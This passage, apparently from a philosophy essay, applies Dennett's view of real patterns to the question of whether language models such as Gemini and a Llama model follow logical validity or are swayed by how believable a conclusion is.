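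The usual objection is that it makes reasoning depend on the observer. Someone who had thought of only the first two hypotheses would have concluded that believability swayed the Llama model, because they were missing a better explanation. More knowledge can also create a difficulty. An engineer with enough computing power could predict every answer Gemini gives under greedy decoding by running its weights, without mentioning logic. If that counts as a better explanation, Gemini follows the logic for us but not for the engineer. The same would be true of a person whose brain someone could simulate.

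Dennett replied that the patterns are real whether or not anyone uses them. The engineer who predicts the model's answers by running its weights gets every one right but misses a much simpler truth, that the model accepts an argument when its conclusion follows. This reply is good when one simple description is clearly better than the others, as it is for Gemini. When two descriptions do about equally well, one observer may prefer the simpler one and another the slightly more accurate one. Dennett accepted that there may then be no further fact about which observer is right.
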